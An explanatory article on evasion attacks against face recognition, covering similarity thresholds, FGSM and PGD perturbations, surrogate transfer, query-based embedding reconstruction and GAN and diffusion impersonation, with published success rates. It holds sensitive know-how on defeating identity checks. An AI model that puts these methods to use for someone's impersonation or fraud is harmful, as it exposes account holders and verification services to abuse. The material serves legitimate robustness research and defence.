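# Evasion attacks on face recognition and learned visual prompts as a defence

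## How does face recognition decide who someone is, and what is an evasion attack?

Face recognition automatically compares images of faces to confirm or find out who a person is. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it when customers open accounts from home, and police forces use it to search photograph collections. An evasion attack is a change to a face, or to an image of one, that makes the system err during recognition, either by failing to recognise the person or by mistaking them for somebody else. The change may be a shift in pixel values too faint to see, or paint on the cheeks.

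One proposed defence is the visual prompt, a learned addition to a vision model's input. It can be a pattern of pixels laid over the image or a few extra vectors that enter the network alongside it. The prompt changes the model's behaviour while the trained weights stay fixed, so it takes little compute. Most robustness tests of prompts used general image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A face recogniser has no fixed set because it must handle people who were not in its training data.

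### From image to decision

Suppose a traveller, Anna, scans her passport with a phone and then photographs herself. Software first finds the face in each picture. It then rotates and crops the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and resizes it to the network's input size, commonly 112 by 112 pixels. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) groups these steps with noise removal as pre-processing. Any alteration an attacker makes before this point must survive the cropping and resizing.

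Many systems also run a liveness check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)* describes this as measuring anatomical features or reactions to determine whether a living person is present at the camera. Some checks ask the user to blink or turn their head, while passive checks use only the captured picture. Neither kind determines whose face it is.

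That is the recogniser's part. A neural network reduces the aligned face to an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart. The system computes one embedding from the passport photograph and one from the new picture, and compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

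The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their vector lengths. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. If the score reaches the match threshold, the system reports that the two faces belong to the same person.

In a simplified example, each embedding has three numbers instead of 512. Anna's passport photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the threshold is 0.6. Every embedding in the table has length 1, so the similarity between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For Anna's new photograph, that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

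| Photograph compared with Anna's passport | Embedding | Similarity | Decision at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, new photograph | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | match |
| Ben, a stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | no match |
| Anna, altered so as not to match | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | no match |
| Ben, altered so as to match Anna | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | match |

Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. If they raise it to 0.7, the system rejects Ben's altered photograph, but it also rejects a genuine photograph of Anna that was taken in bad light and scores 0.65.

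Scores from different algorithms also have no common scale. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST specialist who tests commercial algorithms, compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failed match.

### Verification, identification and their errors

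Anna's case is verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether someone is the person in the passport. Identification is one-to-many. The system compares a face with every entry in a gallery of enrolled people and returns whoever is similar enough, or nobody.

In either task, the system can make a false match, where it takes two different people for the same person, or a false non-match, where it takes two pictures of one person for different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

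The FMR is an average, and the rate can vary widely between demographic groups, making impersonation much easier in some than in others. Grother reports that, at one fixed threshold, a 2023 algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland and about 1 in 72 for women over 65 born in Nigeria.

In identification, every extra person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. With N people enrolled, the probability that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false match is

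1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors produce about five false alarms a day. Put 12 million people in the gallery at the same threshold and, by the same formula, practically every search returns a false match.

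The usual way to limit false alarms as the gallery grows is to raise the threshold, although some algorithms hold their false alarm rate roughly constant anyway. A higher threshold makes impersonation harder, but it also makes it easier for an enrolled person to avoid being recognised, because a smaller drop in similarity is enough to prevent a match.

Police searches often don't use a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the eight most similar, and a human examines them. To evade the search, a person has to drop off the list, and a modest loss of similarity may still leave them at the top.

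### Dodging, impersonation and the two senses of "evasion"

In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to avoid being matched to their own identity, while in an impersonation attack they try to be matched to a chosen other person. In the table, the altered photograph of Anna is a dodging attack and the altered photograph of Ben is an impersonation attack. According to the text of a biometrics standard on nlfnorm.cz, impersonation is harder because an impostor typically has to defeat the liveness check, pass the quality checks and also match, while someone concealing their identity does not have to match anybody.

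Authors use the word "evasion" in two senses. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, applies it to any modification of a deployed model's input that changes the prediction to suit the attacker, which includes both dodging and impersonation. In biometrics the word often means only dodging, as opposed to impersonation. Grother uses it this way, as do Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. The broad sense suits a discussion of defences better, since largely the same methods produce both kinds of attack.

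Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, keep the narrow sense but add that impersonation is by definition a form of evasion, because trying to look like someone else means trying not to look like yourself. This is reasonable as a description of intent, but an altered photograph can match someone else and still match the person in it. Ben's altered photograph scores 0.64 against Anna and 0.96 against his own unaltered one, so he would match both. Morphed passport photographs exploit this by blending two faces so that both people can use one document.

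Poisoning, unlike evasion, takes place during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies training samples or tampers with the model's parameters. An attacker might add mislabelled photographs to the training set, for example, rather than paint their face before walking past a camera. NIST notes that backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model.

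People evade face recognition for different reasons. Fraudsters impersonate someone to get into a bank account, a phone or a building, and dodge to get past a watchlist or to enrol a second time under another name. Others do not want to be tracked. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face-paint patterns for people who want privacy at protests and parades. The Luxembourg Army funded the work. Researchers attack systems to measure them. Tremoço and colleagues generated 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks for the private test set of their 2025 competition.

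### What the attacker knows and can change

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and therefore its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals, but can send images to the system and study the answers, or build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. Tremoço and colleagues computed their attacks on a surrogate, a publicly available model of the widely used face recogniser ArcFace, and excluded that model from the evaluation. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, for instance an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

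Few real attackers have white-box access to a bank's recogniser. The main reason to test with it anyway, as NIST explains, is to find out how well a system resists attack in the worst case. If black-box attacks fail, that shows only that particular attackers, using particular surrogates, did not succeed.

An attacker may know the model without knowing the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind and targets the whole defended system. This distinction matters for visual prompts because a prompt is added to a fixed model that may be public. If an attacker downloads that model and attacks it without the prompt, the attack doesn't target the deployed system, so a high score against it is weak evidence of robustness.

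An attacker is also limited by their access to the image. Someone who controls a stored image, such as a photograph on a website or an uploaded identity picture, can alter every pixel. Someone who controls the device can carry out an injection attack, which bypasses the physical camera and feeds a digital image or video into the system through a virtual one. Ngan and colleagues describe virtual cameras as hard to tell from physical ones on personal devices. A person walking through a station can change only their own face and what they wear on it, because somebody else controls the camera, the light and the processing.

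Wang and colleagues write the two situations as two formulas. A digital attack adds a perturbation δ to the whole image x:

x_adv = x + δ

A physical attack replaces part of the image with a patch or pattern p, and a mask M, equal to 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, marks where:

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

### How large a change, and how often it works

Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the whole photograph, so experimenters set a perturbation budget. The most common is an L∞ budget, which limits the largest change to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four steps. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less for the others. An L0 budget limits how many values may change, but not how much each one changes.

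A limit per pixel and an L2 limit are not interchangeable. Changing all 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 pixel colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 3, but an L2 budget of 3 would also allow a few very visible spots. For worn or painted attacks, a limit per pixel makes little sense, and the constraints concern area and practicality instead. For example, Borsukiewicz and colleagues required each painted stripe to be at least one sixteenth of the image width, because nobody can paint very fine lines on a face by hand.

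Experimenters then measure the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the system still handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The two need not add up to 100%, because their denominators can differ. Suppose a system handles 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly before any attack, and a dodging attack overturns 380 of those. Robust accuracy is 57%. The attack success rate is 40% if the experimenter counts only the 950 photographs that were correct before the attack, and 43% if the experimenter counts all 1,000 and treats the 50 existing errors as successes.

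Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing the attack and its budget. A system with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255 may have almost none at 16/255, or at 4/255 against a better attack. With physical attacks, even the same design can give very different figures. Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised a chevron pattern against TransFace, a face recogniser built on a transformer network, and tested it on ten models. They first used an image generator to add the pattern to existing photographs, and later painted it by hand on volunteers, 20 of whom took part in the study.

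| Recognition accuracy with the same chevron pattern | Generated images | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Mean of ten models | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The attack looks highly effective in the top left figure but much weaker against TransFace on real faces. The volunteers' photographs were also easy for the recognisers, because they were well lit and of high quality, and all the pictures of each person were taken on one day. The paint lowered the similarity scores towards the thresholds, but often not past them. Several participants nevertheless reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a pattern, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that the phones use a stricter threshold.

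## How is an attack on a digital face image computed?

An attacker who can edit every pixel of a photograph has an enormous number of small edits to choose from. Most methods look for edits that lower or raise the similarity score. If the attacker has the model, they can use calculus to find which edits change the score most. Without the model, they have to find those edits indirectly.

### The attacker's goal as a formula

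Write f(x) for the embedding of an image x, and let r be a reference photograph. The similarity of an altered image x′ to the reference is

s(x′) = cos(f(x′), f(r))

In a dodging attack, r is another photograph of the attacker, who looks for the x′ that makes s as small as possible while

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original photograph and ε is the perturbation budget. In an impersonation attack, r shows the chosen victim, and the attacker makes s as large as possible within the same budget. The match threshold does not appear in either formula. An attacker who does not know it can simply push the similarity as far as the budget allows.

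In *RobFR*, a library for testing face recognisers against attacks, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) write both goals using the squared distance between embeddings instead of their cosine similarity, s. The two forms are equivalent for embeddings of length 1, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2s. Their threshold for ArcFace, a squared distance of 1.432, corresponds to a similarity of 0.284.

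The impersonation formula puts no condition on the attacker's own identity, so an attacker who also wants to avoid being matched to their own identity has to add a second term. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) combines a "pull" term, 1 minus the similarity to the target, with a "push" term that penalises similarity to the original person. The pull term has twice the weight of the push term, which falls to zero once the image is far enough from the original identity.

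### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image once. The attacker runs the photograph through the network, computes s, and works backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient g. For each colour value in the image, g gives the rate at which s rises as that value rises. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights, but here the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

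To dodge, the attacker moves every value by the full budget in the direction that lowers the similarity:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(g)

The sign is +1 where the gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative. For impersonation, the minus in the formula becomes a plus. The attack then sets any value outside the valid colour range to the nearest valid value.

It may seem wasteful to throw away the size of the gradient and keep only its sign. But for a small change δ the similarity is nearly linear:

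s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

When the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can choose each δ independently. Each term is lowest when its δ has the largest allowed size and the opposite sign to the gradient. An L2 limit applies to the length of the whole change, so the attacker does best by changing values more where the gradient is larger. The best step then points in the direction opposite to the gradient and has the maximum allowed length.

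Suppose a photograph of Anna scores 0.62 against her passport and she wants it to score 0.30. The 112 by 112 pixel image has 37,632 colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Her budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157 per value. By the linear estimate, FGSM lowers the similarity by

0.0157 × 37,632 × (mean absolute gradient)

A mean absolute gradient of only about 0.00054 is enough for a drop of 0.32. Each value then contributes less than 0.00001 to the drop, but all 37,632 contributions have the same sign, so they add up.

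Random noise of the same strength would barely change the similarity, because about half of the pixel changes would raise it and half would lower it, and most of the effect would cancel. If all the gradients were equally large, the typical net change would be 0.32 divided by the square root of 37,632, or about 0.0016. This is nearly 200 times smaller than the change the attack achieves. That is why a recogniser can cope well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attack that is no easier to see than the grain.

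Real recognisers are at least as sensitive as the one in the example. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded on pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. The median smallest budget for dodging ArcFace with FGSM was 1.97 colour levels out of 255, less than half of Anna's budget.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

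The linear estimate is only reliable near the original image. As the image changes, so does the gradient, and a single large step may overshoot or go the wrong way for some values. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the similarity at the current image.
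3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that helps.
4. If a value is now further than ε from the original, move it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For dodging, one round is

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t − α · sign(∇s(x_t)))

where "clip" stands for step 4. A random start is essential if the attacker has only one photograph and uses it as its own reference. The similarity is then 1, its maximum, and the gradient there is zero.

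Yang and colleagues set the step size α to 1.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With 20 steps and a budget of 4/255, each step is 0.3/255. A pixel value can therefore reach the edge of the budget with steps left to move back if the gradient changes sign.

They ran the basic iterative method, the version that starts from the original photograph, because PGD gave similar results. The attacker had full knowledge of each of the 15 undefended recognisers they tested. Against one built on the ResNet50 network, the median smallest budget needed to dodge fell from 2.64 levels with FGSM to 1.59 with the iterated attack. Across all 15, the iterated attack needed a median of 1.06 to 1.78 levels to dodge and 0.77 to 1.41 to impersonate. Image files normally store whole levels, so an attacker would have to round some of these budgets up, but a change of one or two levels is still invisible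 to most people.

Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging, but in this test it needed a smaller change on 14 of the 15 models. This is probably because of the thresholds, which were chosen for the highest accuracy on LFW. A low threshold, such as ArcFace's 0.284, is easy for an impostor to reach and hard for a dodger to get below.

### Attacking a hidden model through a surrogate

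Attacks computed on a surrogate often work on the target too, because recognisers trained for the same task arrange faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that good recognisers are almost isometric, meaning that two faces are about as similar in one model's embedding space as in another's.

The surrogate matches the target model only roughly, and the match is worse for some faces than for others. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) tested a 20-step PGD dodging attack with an L2 budget of 0.75 on open-source recognisers. On the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images from both LFW and FairFace, a more demographically varied set. When the attacked images were transferred to another model, the success rate was 87.6% on LFW but only 5.3% on FairFace. More than three quarters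 of the faces in LFW and in a widely used training set are white, compared with fewer than a quarter in FairFace. The two models seem to respond similarly to the kinds of face that dominate their training data and differently to the rest. A high transfer rate on LFW may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a more varied population.

An attack can also fail to transfer because it fits its surrogate too closely. Yang and colleagues found that face recognisers rely on different parts of the same face, so a perturbation made for the parts one model uses may miss those another uses. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) identifies transferability as a focus of recent methods, and most of the improvements work like the techniques that stop a model from memorising its training data.

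Momentum is the simplest of them. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running sum:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇s(x_t) / ‖∇s(x_t)‖₁

The next step follows the sign of this sum. With μ = 1, every earlier gradient has the same weight as the latest one. Directions that recur in many steps build up while erratic ones cancel, and the recurring directions are more likely to affect other models' outputs too.

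With input diversity, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to faces. At every step, their attack covers four small squares centred on randomly chosen landmarks, such as points around the eyes or nose, so that it has to use the rest of the face as well. In their tests at a budget of 8/255, this attack transferred better than one using momentum alone.

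Attackers can also average the gradients from several surrogates. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which generates altered faces with a diffusion model, uses three. But attackers have to obtain each surrogate, and public models may resemble each other.

#### Making many surrogates from one

Zhou, Yin and colleagues turned a single public recogniser into a varied collection of recognisers in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (CVPR computer vision conference, 2025). Their impersonation attack has two stages.

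In the first stage, Zhou and colleagues train the surrogate further on a public set of faces. Developers usually publish only the part of a recogniser that produces embeddings, without the final layer, or head, which assigns training photographs to identities, so the researchers start with a random head. They train one copy of the network from its published weights and another from entirely random weights, and save snapshots of both at intervals. An early snapshot recognises faces less accurately than the finished network, but it makes different mistakes, and this variety is useful to the attacker.

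The second stage makes each surrogate harder to fool. As the image passes through a snapshot, this stage adds small changes to the network's intermediate results that work against the attack. It averages the attack's loss over all these hardened snapshots, takes a small step as in PGD, and repeats this up to 200 times. A perturbation that still works on the hardened snapshots depends less on the details of any one model.

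They tested the attack on LFW with a budget of 10/255 and a threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.1%. The surrogate was MobileFace, a small recogniser. The last column of the table is the average over four recognisers that had undergone adversarial training, meaning their training data included attacked images.

| Attack success rate, MobileFace as surrogate | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Adversarially trained models |
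|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Input diversity | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| Original and the two fully trained copies | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| Original and snapshots | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| Original and snapshots, all hardened | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

Much of the gain comes from snapshots taken in the middle of training, which roughly double the success rate against FaceNet compared with the fully trained copies alone. Hardening adds almost as much again on IR152. The plain attack rarely succeeds against IR152 but succeeds in 73.4% of cases against IRSE50, so testing it on only one of these models would give a misleading picture of how easily attacks transfer.

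With FaceNet as the surrogate, success rates on six other recognisers ranged from 77.1% to 89.3%, compared with 57.1% to 70.2% for an earlier method. To achieve this, the attacker must complete two training runs on a large set of faces before the first attack.

An attack's success rate can overstate its effect, because some unaltered images would also have counted as successes. In *Adv-TGD*, between 0.8% and 13.6% of the original photographs already matched the target person, depending on the dataset and recogniser. At the upper end of that range, an attack with a 20% success rate would have raised the match rate by only 6.4 percentage points.

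#### One perturbation for all of a person's photographs

Dodging also transfers well, even when the attacker does not compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is meant to protect the photographs people post online. The system generates a handful of synthetic pictures of a person from one photograph, then uses PGD-like steps to find a single perturbation that moves all of them towards a very dissimilar identity. The person can add this perturbation to any later photograph.

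With ArcFace as the surrogate, the nearest match was somebody else in 77.2% of searches against CosFace and 96.9% against a recogniser called IR50. The average over six target models was 85.4%. It fell to 79.3% when the right person had to be missing from the five nearest matches, which is closer to what someone would need to stay off a police candidate list. The system allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail than elsewhere, so these figures do not correspond to one uniform limit on changes across the image.

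### What the target's face detector does to an attack

Many transfer tests start with faces that are already cropped and resized, so they leave out this preprocessing, which the attacker may not know either. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested preprocessing separately in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They let the attacker know the recogniser, ArcFace, but changed the software that detects and crops the face and the method that shrinks the crop to the network's input size.

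The study tested three dodging attacks, with budgets of 8/255 or 12/255, on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities, using seven face detectors. When the attacker and the target used the same detector, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%. The table shows results for LowKey, an iterated attack with a budget of 8/255, prepared with the MTCNN detector. The last column is for a modified version of LowKey that allows for different preprocessing.

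| Detector used by the target | Mean similarity to the same photograph unaltered | Attack success rate | Success rate of the modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN (same as attacker) | −0.58 | 100% | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.04 | 98% | 100% |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96% | 100% |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94% | 100% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% | 90% |

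A different crop changes the position and scale of the face in the network's input. In the worked example, the attack worked because tens of thousands of tiny changes each had the right sign for their position. If the pattern is shifted by a few pixels, many of the signs are wrong and the changes begin to cancel like random noise. Croft and colleagues also found that the crop alters which parts of the face the recogniser relies on. RetinaFace and YOLOv8 crop much as MTCNN does, and the attack loses little strength with them. But in the comparison Croft and colleagues checked, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much strength the attack lost.

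A weakened attack can still succeed. With Dlib, the mean similarity rises from −0.58 to 0.56, but 96% of the attacks still work. With OpenCV, the similarity rises less, yet far more attacks fail. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, at a false match rate of 5%, so the same similarity can be a match in one system and not in another. That rate is very lenient, and a stricter system would be easier to dodge.

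The resizing method mattered much less. Four common methods gave nearly the same similarities, with one exception. An attack with momentum, prepared with nearest-neighbour resizing, had almost no effect when the target used any other method, leaving the image at a similarity of 0.99 to the original. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the others. The attacker's gradient therefore reaches only the pixels that are kept, and a method that averages the whole block dilutes the change. This cannot be the full explanation, because the attack was also weak, at a similarity of 0.87, when the target used nearest-neighbour resizing.

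Attackers can compensate by averaging over many versions of the preprocessing, as they do with surrogates. At every step, Croft and colleagues computed the loss for nine variants of the image, five cropped by randomly chosen detectors and four resized by random amounts and methods. Against OpenCV, this raised the success rate of LowKey from 66% to 90% and that of the momentum attack from 69% to 89%. The attacks became weaker against the detector they were originally built for, but still worked. The random detectors came from the same software library as the targets, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work against a detector the attacker had never seen.

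All these tests favour the attacker because Croft and colleagues located each face in the original photograph and used the same crop after adding the perturbation. A real system would search for the face again in the altered image. When they detected the face again with MTCNN, the perturbation shifted the crop slightly, and the mean similarity for LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The attacker in that test knew both the recogniser and the detector.

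### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the target system does not have to guess its preprocessing, because the images pass through the system's own detector and recogniser and the results reflect both. How the attacker can use these results depends on whether the system returns a similarity score or only "match" or "no match".

An attacker who can see the scores can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly, submitting it, and measuring how much the score changes. Estimating one gradient by testing all 37,632 values separately would take 37,632 queries, so attackers test random combinations of values or use only simpler patterns. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch from soft round blobs, adding them one at a time according to their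 effect on the score. This took about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, and the patch also worked on FaceNet.

Thousands of queries cost money and may exceed a service's limits. The service can also recognise the attack, because each image is a slight variation on the last. Kim and colleagues (2026) report that many earlier score-based attacks needed 4,000 to 300,000 queries, but that about 100 can be enough if the attacker uses the geometry of the embedding space.

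Each score measures how closely the embedding of a face the attacker has submitted points in the same direction as the enrolled person's embedding. If the attacker has a surrogate model whose embedding space resembles the target's, 100 scores give the hidden embedding's approximate position along 100 directions. Most of its 512 dimensions remain undetermined, but a match does not require all of them. Kim and colleagues (2025) prove that if a random embedding with d dimensions is projected onto k of them, the expected squared similarity between the original and the projection is k/d. For k = 100 and d = 512, the typical similarity is about √(100/512) = 0.44, which many systems would accept as a match.

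The attacker then needs a model that turns the estimated embedding back into a picture. This picture is a newly generated face, not an altered photograph, so no perturbation budget applies. The same 100 faces can also be used for every victim without adjustment, so the queries leave no trail of successive adjustments. The 2025 version requires the attacker to have the target system compare the 100 faces with each other once beforehand, which takes 10,000 comparisons if every ordered pair is counted.

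By the same formula, a threshold τ requires at least d × τ² queries, or about 60 for a threshold of 0.34 and about 185 for 0.6, so a strict threshold offers some protection. In the 2026 experiments, an earlier 100-query attack produced a match in only about 0.2% of cases against a transformer-based recogniser on LFW, at a threshold meant to allow one false match in a million. Kim and colleagues then chose query faces along the directions in which real faces vary most, and improved the reconstruction of the picture. With at most 100 queries and equally strict thresholds, they succeeded against open-source recognisers in between 32.63% and 89.27% of cases.

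An operator can block this calculation by returning only the decision, although Kim and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that European rules on explaining automated decisions may be an obstacle. An attacker can still use the decisions alone. In a decision-based impersonation attack, the attacker starts with an image that the system already matches to the victim, such as a photograph of the victim, and changes it little by little towards their own photograph. They keep a change only if the answer is still "match", so the image gradually comes to look like the attacker while the system still accepts it as the victim. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the attack needs very many queries, and each query depends on the answer before it. The operator can therefore again look for a trail of near-identical images.

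## How do attacks work with generated faces, makeup, accessories and light?

Limiting a perturbation to a few colour levels keeps an attack invisible, but many attackers do not need invisibility. A large change also works if it looks ordinary, as makeup does, or if nobody is watching the camera. Some of these attacks use a generative model to produce a new image file, while others change what a camera records.

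### Searching for a natural-looking face

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the other network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After training on faces, the generator turns most latent codes into believable faces, and a small change to the code alters a feature such as the smile, hair or jaw width.

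An attacker can search through latent codes instead of pixel values. If G is the generator and w the latent code, an impersonation attack looks for the w that maximises

s(G(w)) − λ · D(G(w), x)

Here s is the similarity to the victim's reference photograph, x is the attacker's photograph, and D measures how different two pictures look to a person. λ sets how much appearance counts relative to similarity. The attacker backpropagates the gradient through the recogniser and the generator to w. The result may differ from x by more than the usual pixel budgets allow, but it still tends to look like a face because the generator mostly produces faces.

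*Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose the visible change with a text prompt, such as "a female face with red lipstick". Li and colleagues find the latent code with which StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, reproduces the attacker's photograph. A second network combines this code with the prompt and a surrogate's output for the victim's picture to produce a new code. Training rewards similarity to the victim and agreement with the prompt, and penalises other visible changes. To help the attack transfer, they hold back one randomly chosen surrogate in each round and check the attack against it.

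Each of four recognisers served in turn as the hidden target, while the other three were surrogates. The threshold allowed a false match rate of 1%. On photographs of celebrities, the attack's success rate ranged from 42.3% against FaceNet to 78.4% against IRSE50. On photographs of Korean singers, it ranged from 39.6% to 82.3%, again with FaceNet lowest and IRSE50 highest. Adv-Diffusion, an earlier attack without text control, was slightly better against IRSE50 on both datasets and equal or worse against the other recognisers.

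These conditions probably favour the attacker, because Li and colleagues had fine-tuned all four recognisers on the two datasets they used for testing. A company's own recogniser would have less in common with the surrogates. Li and colleagues also submitted faces to two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, but they report average confidence scores, so readers cannot tell how many of the faces the services would have accepted.

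### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Stable Diffusion, the one behind the 2026 attacks, works on a compressed version of the picture, which makes it cheaper to run. *Adv-TGD* turns it into an impersonation tool with a loop of four steps:

1. Compress the attacker's photograph and add a fixed amount of noise.
2. Let the model predict the noise, subtract it, and decode the result into a picture.
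3. Compare the picture with the victim, using the surrogate recognisers.
4. Use the gradient to adjust a small set of extra weights in the diffusion model, and repeat.

The extra weights work for only one pair of attacker and victim, and the rest of the model stays fixed. A mask confines the edit to the face. Producing one image takes about 98 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

The loss stops rewarding similarity to the victim once the picture scores safely above each surrogate's match threshold. Another term penalises any remaining similarity to the attacker. Removing that penalty lowered the success rate against the recogniser IR152 from 91.0% to 85.6%. The name stands for "adversarial text-guided diffusion", but the text contributes little to the attack, which still succeeded in 89.8% of cases without it.

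The table gives the success rates that *Adv-TGD* reports on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs. The threshold again allows a false match rate of 1%.

| Attack success rate on CelebA-HQ | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 2.1% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| P3-Mask (pixel noise) | 71.3% | 80.9% | 58.4% | 67.6% |
| CLIP2Protect (makeup from a GAN) | 46.2% | 78.5% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
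| Attack by Li and colleagues (GAN) | 52.5% | 76.2% | 40.7% | 71.9% |
| DiffAIM (diffusion) | 80.6% | 90.4% | 64.1% | 93.1% |
| *Adv-TGD* (diffusion) | 90.6% | 94.8% | 63.4% | 96.2% |

Both GAN attacks are weaker than the pixel noise against three of the four models, so the main advantage of a GAN is a more natural picture. The diffusion attacks are stronger than the noise against all four. FaceNet is the hardest model to fool, and *Adv-TGD* does slightly worse against it than DiffAIM. These figures use a false match rate of 1%, which is far looser than the one in a million that Kim and colleagues used for their query attacks. A stricter threshold would lower all of the figures.

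In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) drop the mask and let the model adjust the whole picture, which they say avoids visible edges around the face. They report an average success rate of 84.86% over the same four recognisers and two datasets, compared with 85.90% for their *Adv-TGD*. However, each of the eight *DiffAttack* success rates is 0.988 times the corresponding *Adv-TGD* rate, to within rounding. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the *DiffAttack* figures should not count as independent confirmation of the *Adv-TGD* figures.

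#### How natural the pictures are

Three measures of image quality are reported for both attacks. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls as the average size of the pixel changes grows, so higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better.

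| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (pixel noise) | 33.21 dB | 0.924 | 38.73 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 28.85 dB | 0.805 | 22.58 |
| *Adv-TGD* | 27.15 dB | 0.981 | 27.26 |
| *DiffAttack* | 24.54 dB | 0.961 | 27.58 |

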